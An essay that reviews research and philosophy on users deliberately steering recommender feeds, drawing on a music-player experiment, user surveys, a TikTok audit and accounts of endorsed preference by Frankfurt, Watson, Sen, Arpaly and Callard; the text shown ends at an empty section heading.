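# Deliberate steering of learning systems: endorsed preference or manipulation to be corrected

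## What steering a learner means

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, songs or posts a person sees next, learn what people want mainly from records of what they do. Many users know this, and some skip a song they like, or give a thumbs-up to one they can't stand, so that the program will choose differently later. Computer scientists call this "strategization"; a plainer word is steering. This is a problem for the system's designer, because the skipped song could be good evidence of what the person wants on reflection, or a distortion that the designer has to estimate and remove before the data are of much use.

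Suppose a woman's feed shows her gossip clips and documentaries. Once she starts watching, she spends 10 minutes on the clips but only 4 on a documentary. The next day, she rates how much each was worth to her, giving the clips a 4 and the documentary a 5. She would rather have documentaries, but the feed selects by watch time, so it keeps showing her gossip. One day she stops opening the clips. She finds them no duller than before and would watch for just as long if she started, but she skips them to change what the feed shows her.

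### From minutes to preferences

Her feed is a learner, meaning a system that infers what people want from what they do and uses that to choose what to show or do next. TikTok (2023) says its recommendations draw on likes, shares, follows and comments, among other signals, and describes these as a gauge of what people like and what they would "prefer to skip". PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X released the code of its For You feed in January 2026, and that a neural network had replaced the old hand-written rules. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted probabilities that the user will engage with it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified version of such a formula, in which a likely share counts ten times as much as a likely like and expected viewing time has its own weight. The formula subtracts points for probable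 clickbait and low-quality news, but it has no term for what this particular viewer thought the next day.

If the formula counts only viewing time, it ranks clips above documentaries for the woman, because clips yield 10 minutes of viewing and documentaries yield 4.

Inferring what she wants from the minutes she spends rests on two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that people spend time on what is worth something to them. The second is that a person's response to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that picked it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this second assumption exogeneity. If it holds, someone who skips a video on YouTube would have skipped it whichever algorithm had picked it, so YouTube's engineers can attribute the skip to the video.

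Brown lists six incompatible explanations for a twelve-second view of one video, including that the viewer enjoyed it, found it merely eye-catching, hate-watched it, or had stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. Together they seriously undermine the idea that viewing means valuing. Each explanation could hold just as well under a different algorithm, but the woman's reason for skipping could not, because it refers to the learner itself.

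### Naive behaviour and steering

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) distinguish steering from naive behaviour precisely. Let U(Z, B) be what a person gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B, where B might be "listen for 50 seconds and click like". Someone who behaves naively picks whichever B makes U(Z, B) largest for each item, as if no one were learning from it. Someone who steers picks a way of responding that makes the expected total U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) largest, allowing for how each response affects which items appear later. T is the horizon, the number of interactions the person takes into account. When T is 1, steering is the same as naive behaviour.

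Naive behaviour in this sense stays the same whatever the algorithm. Steering varies with what the person believes about the algorithm, and the belief needn't be true. Cen and colleagues imagine a user who would enjoy a cat video but expects nothing except cats afterwards. If he thinks the app tracks viewing time, he cuts the video short. If he thinks it tracks only likes and comments, he watches the cat and keeps his thumb off the button. (Their experiment with a purpose-built music player found people adapting in much this way.)

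Steering can also mean engaging with content more than one feels like. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60% deliberately curated their feeds. One reported watching videos from the "correct" category to the end, interested or not, and skipping videos from the "wrong" categories. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, describe a fan of a niche subject who likes, comments and watches more than she wants to in the moment so that the subject stays in her feed.

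People can also skip items with the future in mind without trying to steer the system. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore recommendations to stop their own opinions from drifting. If the woman avoided gossip only because she feared acquiring a taste for it, she would be managing her own tastes rather than the feed, though her record of skips might look the same as if she were steering.

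Steering can also leave her worse off at first. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives a model that fits her closely, in which a person decides deliberately whether to open an item, but in-the-moment impulse determines how long they stay. A learner that maximises viewing time will favour documentaries only when her chance of opening a clip, times 10 minutes, is less than 4 minutes. Assuming she opens every documentary, she has to refuse more than six clips in ten. Each refusal loses her a clip she would have rated 4, and each documentary that later replaces a clip gains her 1 point. Suppose the feed switches to documentaries after five refusals. She is then 20 points down and needs 20 documentaries to break even, so someone who looks only ten items ahead would do better to watch the gossip.

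Her skipping is informative partly because she gives something up by doing it. A viewer who rated gossip above documentaries would be making that sacrifice to get a worse feed.

### Two readings of the same skips

A designer could take the skips at face value and treat steered behaviour as a true report of what the person wants. On this face-value reading, the woman gets documentaries next because she opens them and doesn't open clips. On the corrected reading, the designer estimates how she would have behaved without steering and acts on that estimate. Her history from before she began to skip gives an estimate of 10 minutes for clips and 4 for documentaries, so she gets clips next.

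The corrected reading looks perverse here, because she gave up things she would have enjoyed in order to change the feed, and a better correction undoes more of her work. The face-value reading isn't quite right either, because it treats the clips as worthless when she rates them at 4. If documentaries ran short, the feed would offer her cookery videos that she'd rate at 2 before another clip.

Correcting for other people's steering can seem sensible. One participant in Cen and colleagues' music study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk. A learner that took the thumbs-up literally would play them that song again. In the 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues consider a horror fan who also enjoys an occasional comedy, on a platform that can represent only three kinds of viewer (horror only, comedy only, and anything). If he clicks on everything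 he likes, the platform classes him as "anything" and half his feed is comedy. So he stops clicking on comedies and gets a feed of horror, which leaves him better off, though he misses some comedies he would have liked. A designer who could work out what he would have clicked on if he weren't steering, and whose model could represent mixed tastes, could serve him both.

What separates these people from the woman is that their naive behaviour would be a decent guide to what they value. Hers would not. (Recovering naive behaviour is also hard in practice. Cen and colleagues call correcting the data "extremely challenging", because people steer for so many different reasons.)

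Work on robots that learn goals from people has a parallel distinction. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) contrasts a literal human, who just pursues a goal, with a pedagogic human, who acts to teach the robot the goal. If walking on the grass is allowed, the literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while the pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. A robot can interpret a person's behavior as literal or pedagogic, and these interpretations correspond roughly to the face-value and corrected readings.

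Allowing for teaching is only roughly the same as correcting for steering. A robot that allows for teaching infers the goal that the human is teaching, while a feed that corrects for steering infers how the person would have behaved without any teaching. The two results match when people naively do what serves their goals. In the woman's case they differ, because her goal is to watch documentaries but her naive behaviour is to watch gossip. This is one reason to consider a further option, the two-motive reading, which models impulse and considered preference as separate causes of the same behaviour.

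### Strategic means, endorsed ends

The woman's behaviour is strategic because she skips clips for their effect on the learner. "Strategic" can sound insincere, but it describes her means, and she can use such means to serve a preference she endorses (accepts as her own on reflection, and wants the learner to act on). On the facts given, she probably does endorse it.

A person can deliberately steer a system toward a preference they don't endorse. A man trying to give up gambling may click "like" on every betting video he sees so that the tips keep coming. He is planning ahead carefully to satisfy a preference he disowns. What it takes to endorse a preference is disputed. Brown works from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it.

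Some of the suspicion of steering probably comes from a related problem, in which loan applicants adjust their data to look creditworthy. They want approval whether or not they deserve it, so the lender has good reason to undo the adjustment. Cen and colleagues note that people steering a feed are closer to wanting the correct answer. In a model by Haupt and colleagues, the platform and its users share exactly the same goal, but users still steer because the platform has to tell them apart from people with other tastes.

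Some steering is outright deception. One participant in the music study clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on ones they enjoy, hoping that YouTube's algorithm "doesn't know exactly what I want". Even this person's aim was fairly ordinary, to stop seeing the same things repeatedly.

### Steering without inner conflict, and the reverse

The woman also has what economists call inconsistent preferences. She stays with the gossip on impulse, but her reflective preference, what she wants when she thinks about it, is for documentaries. This inconsistency is distinct from steering, since either can occur without the other.

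*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a clear example of inner conflict without steering. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host kindly refills it, while the guest, who wasn't trying to tell the host anything, hopes someone will move it out of reach. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform run purely for its users' happiness would make the same mistake as the host if its engineers read consumption as preference. Knowing about the learner doesn't by itself turn such behaviour into steering. One of Haupt and colleagues' respondents understood that watching certain videos kept them coming, but watched anyway: "I almost always get sucked into watching them."

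The cat video is an example of steering with no inner conflict, because the user would enjoy it and wouldn't regret it but doesn't want forty more. The stock example in this literature, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) repeats, is less clear. In it, a listener skips a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it. That fear doesn't require inner conflict, but the guilt suggests that there may be some.

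The woman wants an aspirational feed, one that matches what she wants to want rather than what she most readily clicks, and she is steering the system to get it. Correction does the most harm when aspiration and steering are combined like this, because once the designer removes the steering from her data, the remaining data reflects only her impulses.

### Accurate about what?

Whether the corrected reading is more accurate, as a designer might still argue, depends on what the learner is meant to predict, which could be the next click, the person's later judgement, or how the person would behave under a different algorithm. Suppose, as an example of the last, that the company switches to a feed that learns only from explicit likes, and the woman knows it. She no longer has a reason to leave the clips unopened, so she opens them again but never likes one.

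| Target | What is true of the woman | Face-value reading | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click, current feed | Skips clips, opens documentaries | Right | Wrong |
| Judgement the next day | Clips 4, documentary 5 | Right order, clips far too low | Wrong order |
| Viewing under a feed that learns only from likes | Opens both, for 10 minutes and 4 | Wrong | Right |

Predictions of the next click are the easiest to score, because the click comes within seconds. Success at predicting clicks is weak evidence of success at anything else. A model could predict every one of the woman's skips, and we still might not know whether she finds gossip worthless or worth a 4. Similarly, Milli and Dragan found that a model that predicts human behaviour better does not necessarily help a robot infer the human's goal.

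A company considering a change to its algorithm needs to know how users would behave under the new one. Suppose the horror fan's platform is thinking of showing less toxic content, and much of the horror he likes counts as toxic. He has never clicked on a comedy, so the platform forecasts that he will click less. In fact, he would start clicking on the comedies he had been avoiding. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform in this position can correctly predict its returns under the current algorithm and still expect a loss from a change that would bring a gain. A trial of the new algorithm may not settle the matter. Cen and colleagues point out in the 2024 study that a rise in likes during a trial could come from users who like the new recommendations less and are clicking more to change them.

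Correction helps with this target only if people would go back to behaving naively, as the woman does with her viewing once it no longer counts. If they would steer the new algorithm too, adapting their behaviour to it, an estimate of their naive behaviour will also mislead, and the designer needs a model of the steering itself.

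## Finding out whether and why a person is steering

Before a designer can model steering, someone has to establish that it is happening. A record of skips is not enough, since the woman who skips gossip clips to change her feed leaves the same record as a man who skips them because gossip bores him.

But they would react differently to news about the learner. Steered behaviour should change when a person's beliefs about the algorithm change, or when they stop expecting recommendations to follow, while naive behaviour should stay the same. If the company announced that skips no longer counted, the bored man would keep skipping, and the woman would probably go back to her gossip.

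This comparison is hard to make on a live platform. Someone who behaves differently gets different recommendations and then reacts to those, so the effects of the belief are hard to separate from the effects of the content. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 study by building their own music player. They told randomly chosen groups different things about how it learned, but picked the songs in the same way for everyone.

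### The music-player experiment

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme scores. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres, and nothing a listener did affected which song came next.

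The three-by-two design had six groups. At the start, half the participants read that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs at the end. The other half read that the researchers wanted to learn what music people in general like. This difference was meant to vary the horizon, since only people expecting recommendations could benefit later from what they did now.

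In the first session, all participants were told to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, some were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some were told that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told nothing new.

People who heard that likes counted gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than people who heard nothing. People who heard that listening time counted gave 3.0 fewer. Expecting recommendations added 3.6. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (The abstract says that the likes group used the buttons 1.9 times as much as the listening-time group. The averages in the body of the paper, 11.7 and 6.4, make it about 1.8.)

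Participants who expected recommendations also made 3.0 more skips in the first five seconds of a song, clicked 6.9 more times on controls such as pause and back, and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were sorting through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from. If so, they gave up some listening pleasure, which would fit the definition of steering.

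A few enthusiasts don't account for the results. Only 4% of people who heard that likes counted gave one rating or none, compared with 15% of those who heard nothing, so the information drew in people who would otherwise have barely used the buttons. Expecting recommendations left the share giving one rating or none almost unchanged but raised the share giving more than 20 from 6% to 17%. It also had a larger effect on people who used music platforms more than once a week (4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for the others), which makes sense if people steer more when good recommendations matter more to them.

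### Obliging participants and honest likes

Any such study may be affected by experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and do it. If a researcher mentions that likes carry more weight, some participants will take that as a request for likes.

Cen and colleagues have several replies. The group who heard about listening time cut back on likes, which their instructions never mentioned. People expecting recommendations clicked more on controls that no instruction mentioned, though they couldn't easily have guessed what was being compared, since each participant saw only one description of the study. Expecting recommendations also led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants, and it is hard to see why a wish to please would produce that difference. They also cite a change in how much listening times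 varied in the likes group, but this evidence is weaker because, by their own account, the result falls just short of significance once they adjust for the number of comparisons.

These replies are convincing about the effect of expecting recommendations, but less so about the effect of being told what counts. If people adjust their likes to improve their own recommendations, being told what counts should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. People who thought they were helping to measure public taste adjusted their likes about as much as people who expected recommendations. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, and habits from Spotify may have carried over, as the researchers had warned. But some participants may have just wanted to be understood, and used whichever signal they thought would be counted.

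People can also adapt to an algorithm without distorting the data. The study's main measure adds likes and dislikes together, and the researchers had no independent record of which songs people enjoyed. Someone who enjoys a song but presses "like" only because it will count has steered by the study's definition, yet the like is sincere. An engineer who removed the extra 3.6 ratings to correct the data might be discarding honest information.

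### How many people report steering

After the experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted between sessions, but these answers didn't reliably identify who had. Among people who said they hadn't changed, those told that likes counted still gave about 2 more ratings, and those told that listening time counted gave over 3 fewer. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may steer without consciously acknowledging it. If so, a designer who relies on asking people will miss some who steer.

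The researchers also asked an open question about whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it outside the study. About 47% described steering, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are uncertain because ChatGPT coded the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classed as steering had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. A single session could easily have given 30% or 65%. The question also included examples, such as giving a thumbs-up just to get similar songs, which may have prompted some of the answers.

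Haupt and colleagues based their figure of nearly 60% on a survey of 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. The respondents were older than TikTok's users generally. They were asked which actions they took to curate their feeds, a wording that implies they took some. Of the respondents, 21% said they made sure to watch the kind of thing they wanted more of, and 17% said they used likes, follows and similar feedback. They might have done much of this anyway.

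They also asked what people would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched, which is closer to the logic of the experiment. Around 30% said they would watch a wider range of things. Ten people would watch content they didn't want to be associated with, nine would watch content that would otherwise clog their feeds, and nine would watch new topics. The gap between the 60% who curate and the 30% who would watch differently in private suggests that much curation doesn't involve giving anything up, though hypothetical answers are weak evidence.

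Later surveys give similar numbers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports a survey in which 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users said they rated items to get more or less of the same. When they saw something they didn't want to see again, 51% on TikTok and 31% on Netflix said they scrolled past it faster than they otherwise would, or changed how they treated other content. Only 4% on either platform said they "liked" things under social pressure. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans in May 2025 and found that 68 had interacted with something to shape their recommendations, and 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason.

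These people all came from paid online panels and may think about algorithms more than most. Still, the results are evidence against a prediction by three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023). In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, they expected users mostly to pick whatever they preferred at the time, and thought that strategic behaviour, "if existent at all", would probably be limited. They doubted that people would reason through something as complex as a whole platform.

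Part of the disagreement is over what counts as strategic. Boutilier and colleagues call it planning, not strategic behavior, when a listener picks a song they don't much want in order to get more of the artist, provided the listener thinks the system is trying to help or follows a fixed policy. By their definition, many of the people in these surveys are not strategic, and the prediction may well be right about users who try to outwit a platform. But the prediction gives a designer little reassurance, because a planned click misleads a learning system just as much as a strategic one if the system treats it as a sign of simple enjoyment.

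### Whether steering works

The music-player experiment couldn't establish whether steering gets people what they want, because songs stayed random throughout the listening sessions. Cen and colleagues leave to future work whether steering makes users better off. They also told participants what the algorithm weighed, whereas people on real platforms have to guess.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) supplies some of the missing evidence by auditing TikTok with test accounts. The researchers had accounts engage with a topic, then had some of them signal a loss of interest. On-topic videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching and 16% for those that signalled only through their viewing behaviour. The share was lower still for accounts that used explicit signals, at about the level of an account with no personalisation.

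So steering by skipping can work, but on these figures someone in the woman's position would still see gossip in about one video in six. Results also varied between runs, with skipping doing as well as explicit signals in two runs out of five for cooking and fitness, and in only one out of five for sports betting. The audit covers TikTok's response to these signals. It doesn't measure how often real users send them or whether they prefer the feed they get.

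*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment that bears on the same mechanism. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause, and its recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted. Feeds shifted from some categories to others, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The users weren't trying to teach the system anything, so this isn't evidence of steering. But the result makes it more plausible that a short spell of unusual behaviour, whatever its cause, can have lasting effects on a feed.

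### Why people steer

The reasons people give fall into roughly five groups, and they don't all favour the same reading of the data.

| Motive | Example | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a temptation | The woman skips gossip that she would watch if she started | Face-value, at least for the order of her preferences |
| Avoiding too much of a liked thing | A listener enjoys a song but withholds the thumbs-up, so that similar artists don't fill the feed | Corrected, if the learner can limit repeats; otherwise face-value |
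| Helping the algorithm | A listener sits through a mediocre song by a favourite artist | Corrected for the song, face-value for the artist |
| Hiding something | A user looks up embarrassing topics only in private mode | Corrected as a prediction, though the user doesn't want anyone to make it |
| Staying unpredictable | A listener plays music they dislike to throw the algorithm off | Corrected for the music, though the wish for variety is real |

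Resisting a temptation is the only clearly aspirational motive, and the surveys offer little direct evidence of it. It isn't among the themes Cen and colleagues found or the categories Haupt and colleagues used. The nearest case is a TikTok user who likes animal videos and comedy when the feed gets too dark, "to get off the darker content for a bit". *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research in which TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared to make their feeds match their identities, which might also be aspirational. The motive could be more common than this suggests. The examples in the music study's question were getting more songs of one kind and avoiding a run of similar advertisements, neither of which involves temptation. People also may not volunteer to a stranger that they can't stop watching gossip.

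People who try to help the algorithm cause the most trouble for a learner that takes clicks literally, because they may click on things that have little to do with what they want. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents to imagine wanting more sport in their feeds, and offered them a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performed in a historic venue and a make-up tutorial. Most chose the beard-cutting tutorial. More than half of respondents explained their choices in this and similar scenarios by associations with gender. A learner that took clicks literally would show people who chose the beard-cutting tutorial more videos like it. A designer would need to know what these people believed about the algorithm to infer that they wanted sport.

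Hiding varies more than the table implies. Several participants in the music study wanted to keep other people's tastes out of their records. One worries when a friend with different taste wants to search on the participant's phone, and another keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one. Their guarded records are better evidence of what they like than unguarded ones would be, and a designer should take them at face value.

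Even the participant who tries to confuse YouTube gives some honest signals. This person subscribes to dozens of channels and sometimes leaves the room with a video playing, then goes to the subscriptions page to watch "the stuff I really want to see". A designer could reasonably trust what the participant plays from that page more than what the participant plays from the feed.

Some people try to influence other users' feeds instead of their own. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of the 100 respondents had interacted with something, or avoided it, for that purpose. Their clicks may reveal what they think others should see but very little about their own tastes.

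An experiment on beliefs and horizons can't distinguish these motives. Cen and colleagues measured average differences between groups, so they couldn't tell which individuals had steered, and they didn't ask whether participants endorsed the preferences behind their clicks. A platform could run a similar experiment by telling some users that nothing they did in one session would affect their feeds. The woman would then open the gossip clips, the horror fan would click on comedies, and the man trying to give up gambling would stop "liking" betting videos. The test would correctly identify all three as steering, but it wouldn't show that the woman endorses the preference she is steering towards while the gambler disowns his.

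## Judging whether the person endorses the preference behind the steering

The woman who skips gossip and the gambler who "likes" betting videos both plan ahead, so planning ahead doesn't make a preference someone's own. Each has two conflicting wants and acts on one at the expense of the other. A designer who hopes to respect people's considered views has to work out which want represents the person. Philosophers were debating this question decades before feeds existed, usually with drug addicts as the example.

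### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action.

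Harry Frankfurt compares addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The wanton addict may also feel torn, but he doesn't care which desire wins.

The woman wants both gossip and documentaries, and she wants the desire for documentaries to decide what she watches. In this she resembles the unwilling addict, except that she has found a way to make the desire she prefers win. The gambler also wants his better desire to win, but he acts on his desire to gamble when he clicks "like" to keep the tips coming.

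Frankfurt's wanton helps explain why planning is weak evidence of endorsement. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he craves, but he has no view about whether to crave it. Someone could therefore plan very far ahead when steering a feed and still have no second-order volitions.

Wanting to have a desire also differs from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel a craving for a drug to understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want to take it. Similarly, a man may wish he longed for opera without wanting to sit through any. If he follows an opera house for that reason, a designer shouldn't fill his feed with arias. The woman already has some desire for documentaries, since she opens every one that appears.

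Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without any moral purpose. A viewer who loves gossip and is glad to love it endorses gossip as fully as the woman endorses documentaries, so a designer can't find endorsed preferences by looking for content that would improve the viewer.

### Why higher-order desires might not settle it

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it just adds another desire to the conflict. The woman might want her taste for documentaries to win, but also want her taste for gossip to win because she is sociable. She would then need a third-order desire to choose between these, and perhaps a fourth-order one.

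Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replies that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire. If someone wholeheartedly wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail, he doesn't need to ask further whether he wants to want that. Watson thinks this reply is either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, not the number of levels, makes a desire one's own. He adds that people can commit to a course of action directly. When they deliberate, they usually ask which option is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be effective. That seems true of the woman, who can think documentaries are a better use of her time without having any theory about her own desires.

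Watson therefore distinguishes motives by their source. When a person values something, she judges it good, and this judgement brings some desire with it. Other desires, such as hunger, persist whatever she judges good. Her values are the ends and principles she would set out, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good life. Together with her factual beliefs, these values produce a judgement about what to do, all things considered, but something else may move her to act.

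A person may see nothing at all to be said for what she wants, or she may value two things and have the stronger desire for the one she values less. Watson illustrates this with two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will make his life more fulfilling, and he counts the lost pleasure as a cost. The other thinks that his urges are the devil's work, and he counts nothing as lost. The woman resembles the man who feels the loss, so her enjoyment of clips should still count for something. If the gambler sees no good whatever in betting, his craving shouldn't count in favour of more betting videos. (It may be unpleasant to resist, but as Watson points out, that is a reason to get rid of a desire, which satisfying it is only one way to do.)

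Watson also notes that some desires affect people's judgement for as long as they last. If the woman rated clips while watching them, she might sincerely rate them above documentaries and regret it later. This is a reason to prefer the next day's ratings. But Watson thinks that real values must have some influence on behaviour. If a man never felt the slightest inclination to act on a value he professed, that would be evidence that he didn't hold it.

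*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values, because he gives no reason to think that people evaluate themselves correctly. Watson has a partial answer. A person can question any one of her values, but only from the standpoint of her other values, and if she disowned them all at once she would have no standpoint left. This explains why the questioning stops, but not why it should stop at sensible values. The gap matters less to a designer who only wants to know whose preference it is, since people can have foolish preferences that are fully their own.

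### Ranking the rankings

Decision theorists have expressed the same idea with preference rankings. In *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), Richard Jeffrey treated preferences as things that a person can have preferences about. Write A ≻ B to mean that someone prefers A to B. The woman's position is then:

clips ≻ documentaries, but (documentaries ≻ clips) ≻ (clips ≻ documentaries)

In words, she prefers clips but would prefer to prefer documentaries.

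One objection is that a minimally rational person can't be in this position. If she thinks clips are better, and preferring documentaries would lead her to watch documentaries instead, then by her own ranking the new preference would make things worse. A defender of Jeffrey could reply that "prefers" refers to what she'd do in the first part of the formula and to what she thinks best in the second. That fits the woman, who watches clips for longer but rates documentaries higher. But the account then looks much like Watson's, and the preference about preferences adds little to the explanation.

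Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists give a person a single ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do and his actual choices. Sen proposed allowing several orderings, along with a ranking of the orderings themselves. The woman has at least three:

| Ordering | From top to bottom |
|---|---|
| Minutes watched once she starts | Clips, documentaries |
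| What she opens while steering | Documentaries, cookery, clips |
| Ratings the next day | Documentaries, clips, cookery |

If she puts the ratings first, a designer learns that she endorses documentaries and that the order implied by her skips is wrong about cookery.

Inferring this ranking from behaviour is difficult. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2024) builds on Sen's critique by looking for ways to relate choices to underlying preferences when people don't consistently maximise anything. Steering alone is not enough to establish the ranking. If the woman's sacrifice of clips she would enjoy showed that she endorses the preference behind her steering, the gambler's likes would also show that he wants to want to gamble.

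### When reflection is worse than impulse

These accounts mostly give priority to the preference a person would defend on reflection, but the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that reflection can misrepresent people. She and Timothy Schroeder use the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Philosophers call acting against one's best judgement akrasia. *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (Llobera, 2017) reports that Arpaly and Schroeder call cases like Huck's inverse akrasia, because what the person does is better than what he judges he should do.

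The woman could be in a similar position. Suppose she grew up among people who despised gossip, and she still thinks of it as trash. But most of the clips are about people in her home town, and watching them helps her stay attached to the place. Documentaries bore her slightly, but she gives them a 5 because she feels she should. A designer who relied on her ratings would help her cut herself off from something she has good reason to care about.

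Arpaly's claim extends beyond morality. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her view that when someone's best judgement is itself badly irrational, following it can be seriously irrational, while acting against it would be only trivially so.

However, nobody could follow this as advice. *acting rationally* (2019) considers someone who judges that she should keep working on a term paper, when she would do better to see a film with friends. If she decided that she should ignore that judgement and go, she would now be judging that she should go. Arpaly accepts this and says that she isn't offering advice. Her point is about how to assess people. Unfortunately, designers do assess people, so an engineer could cite Huck to justify showing the woman more gossip, and a company that profits from viewing time would have a financial interest in accepting that justification.

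Huck's example should make a designer less confident in reflection, but it doesn't justify relying on watch time. On Arpaly's reading, Huck does the right thing for good reasons that he fails to recognise, whereas ten minutes of viewing shows only that something held the woman's attention. Philosophers also disagree about Huck's case. Some see only sympathy overcoming his morality, and others doubt that he acts for a moral reason at all.

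*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses a family of views on which conduct can reveal someone's true values, even values the person doesn't endorse or know about. It concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. A designer could reasonably do the same, because whether the woman stands by a preference is a narrower question than who she really is, and easier to answer.

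### Borrowed, performed and manufactured aspirations

Some aspirations come from other people. Watson describes someone whose upbringing has left him with an aversion to divorce that persists even though he sees no reason to stay married. Watson classes such attitudes with hunger, as desires that are independent of the person's judgment. They resemble values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them, so guilt is poor evidence of endorsement. A listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song may be deferring to a snobbery he would reject if he thought about it.

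Other aspirations are meant to impress people. A man might keep his feed full of lectures for the same reason he keeps *Ulysses* where visitors can see it.

The hardest cases are aspirations that the feed itself has produced. A feed might show someone dieting videos for months, until she wants to be the kind of person who diets, and then treat her clicks as confirmation. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* depicts a society that conditions people to like their lot. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether its citizens might have effective second-order volitions. He suggests that indoctrination needs to be analyzed differently from compulsion, and admits that his own theory has the same gap.

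Frankfurt is willing to ignore where a preference came from. He says that even if someone else had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, the addict might still be fully responsible for taking the drug. This seems too permissive for a designer, whose own system may have conditioned the person. But if an outside cause disqualified a preference, no preference would qualify. The woman, for example, may have got her liking for documentaries from her father.

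It seems more useful to ask whether a person would keep the preference after learning where it came from. The dieter might well give hers up if she learned that the system showed her forty weight-loss videos a day because they kept her watching. The woman would probably keep hers and think fondly of her father.

### Acting for a value one doesn't yet grasp

So far, the woman has known what she values. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who don't yet know. She contrasts the self-cultivator, who develops habits and skills that serve values she already has, with the aspirant, who acquires new values.

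In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard gives the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music. The learner can't yet hear much of what is good in it, but he knows that his appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Callard calls the learner's reason for listening proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value he will understand properly only later. A student who takes a music class just to get a good grade doesn't need such a reason.

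Suppose the woman rated clips at 4 and documentaries at 3, but suspected that she was missing something in the documentaries. She skips clips so that the feed will show her more documentaries and she can learn to appreciate them. She is using the feed to change her tastes as well as to satisfy them. Her skips make the feed worse by her current ratings, and a designer who relied on those ratings would undo their effect. On Callard's account, she is acting reasonably, on an incomplete grasp of what documentaries have to offer.

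In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) considers whether people can give themselves new values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, the person seems only to have worked out what she valued already. If they aren't, it's hard to see how her old self could have been responsible for the change. Callard answers that the aspirant takes her standard from the person she is trying to become, though she has only a partial idea of that person.

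This makes success difficult to recognise. After three months the aspiring woman may rate documentaries at 5, but so may someone whom the feed has conditioned to like them. Callard distinguishes a change that is a person's own work from one that others bring about in her. A designer can look for signs of such work. The aspiring woman began the change herself, keeps it going despite the effort, and could stop if she lost faith in it.

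### Whether there is a consistent person to find

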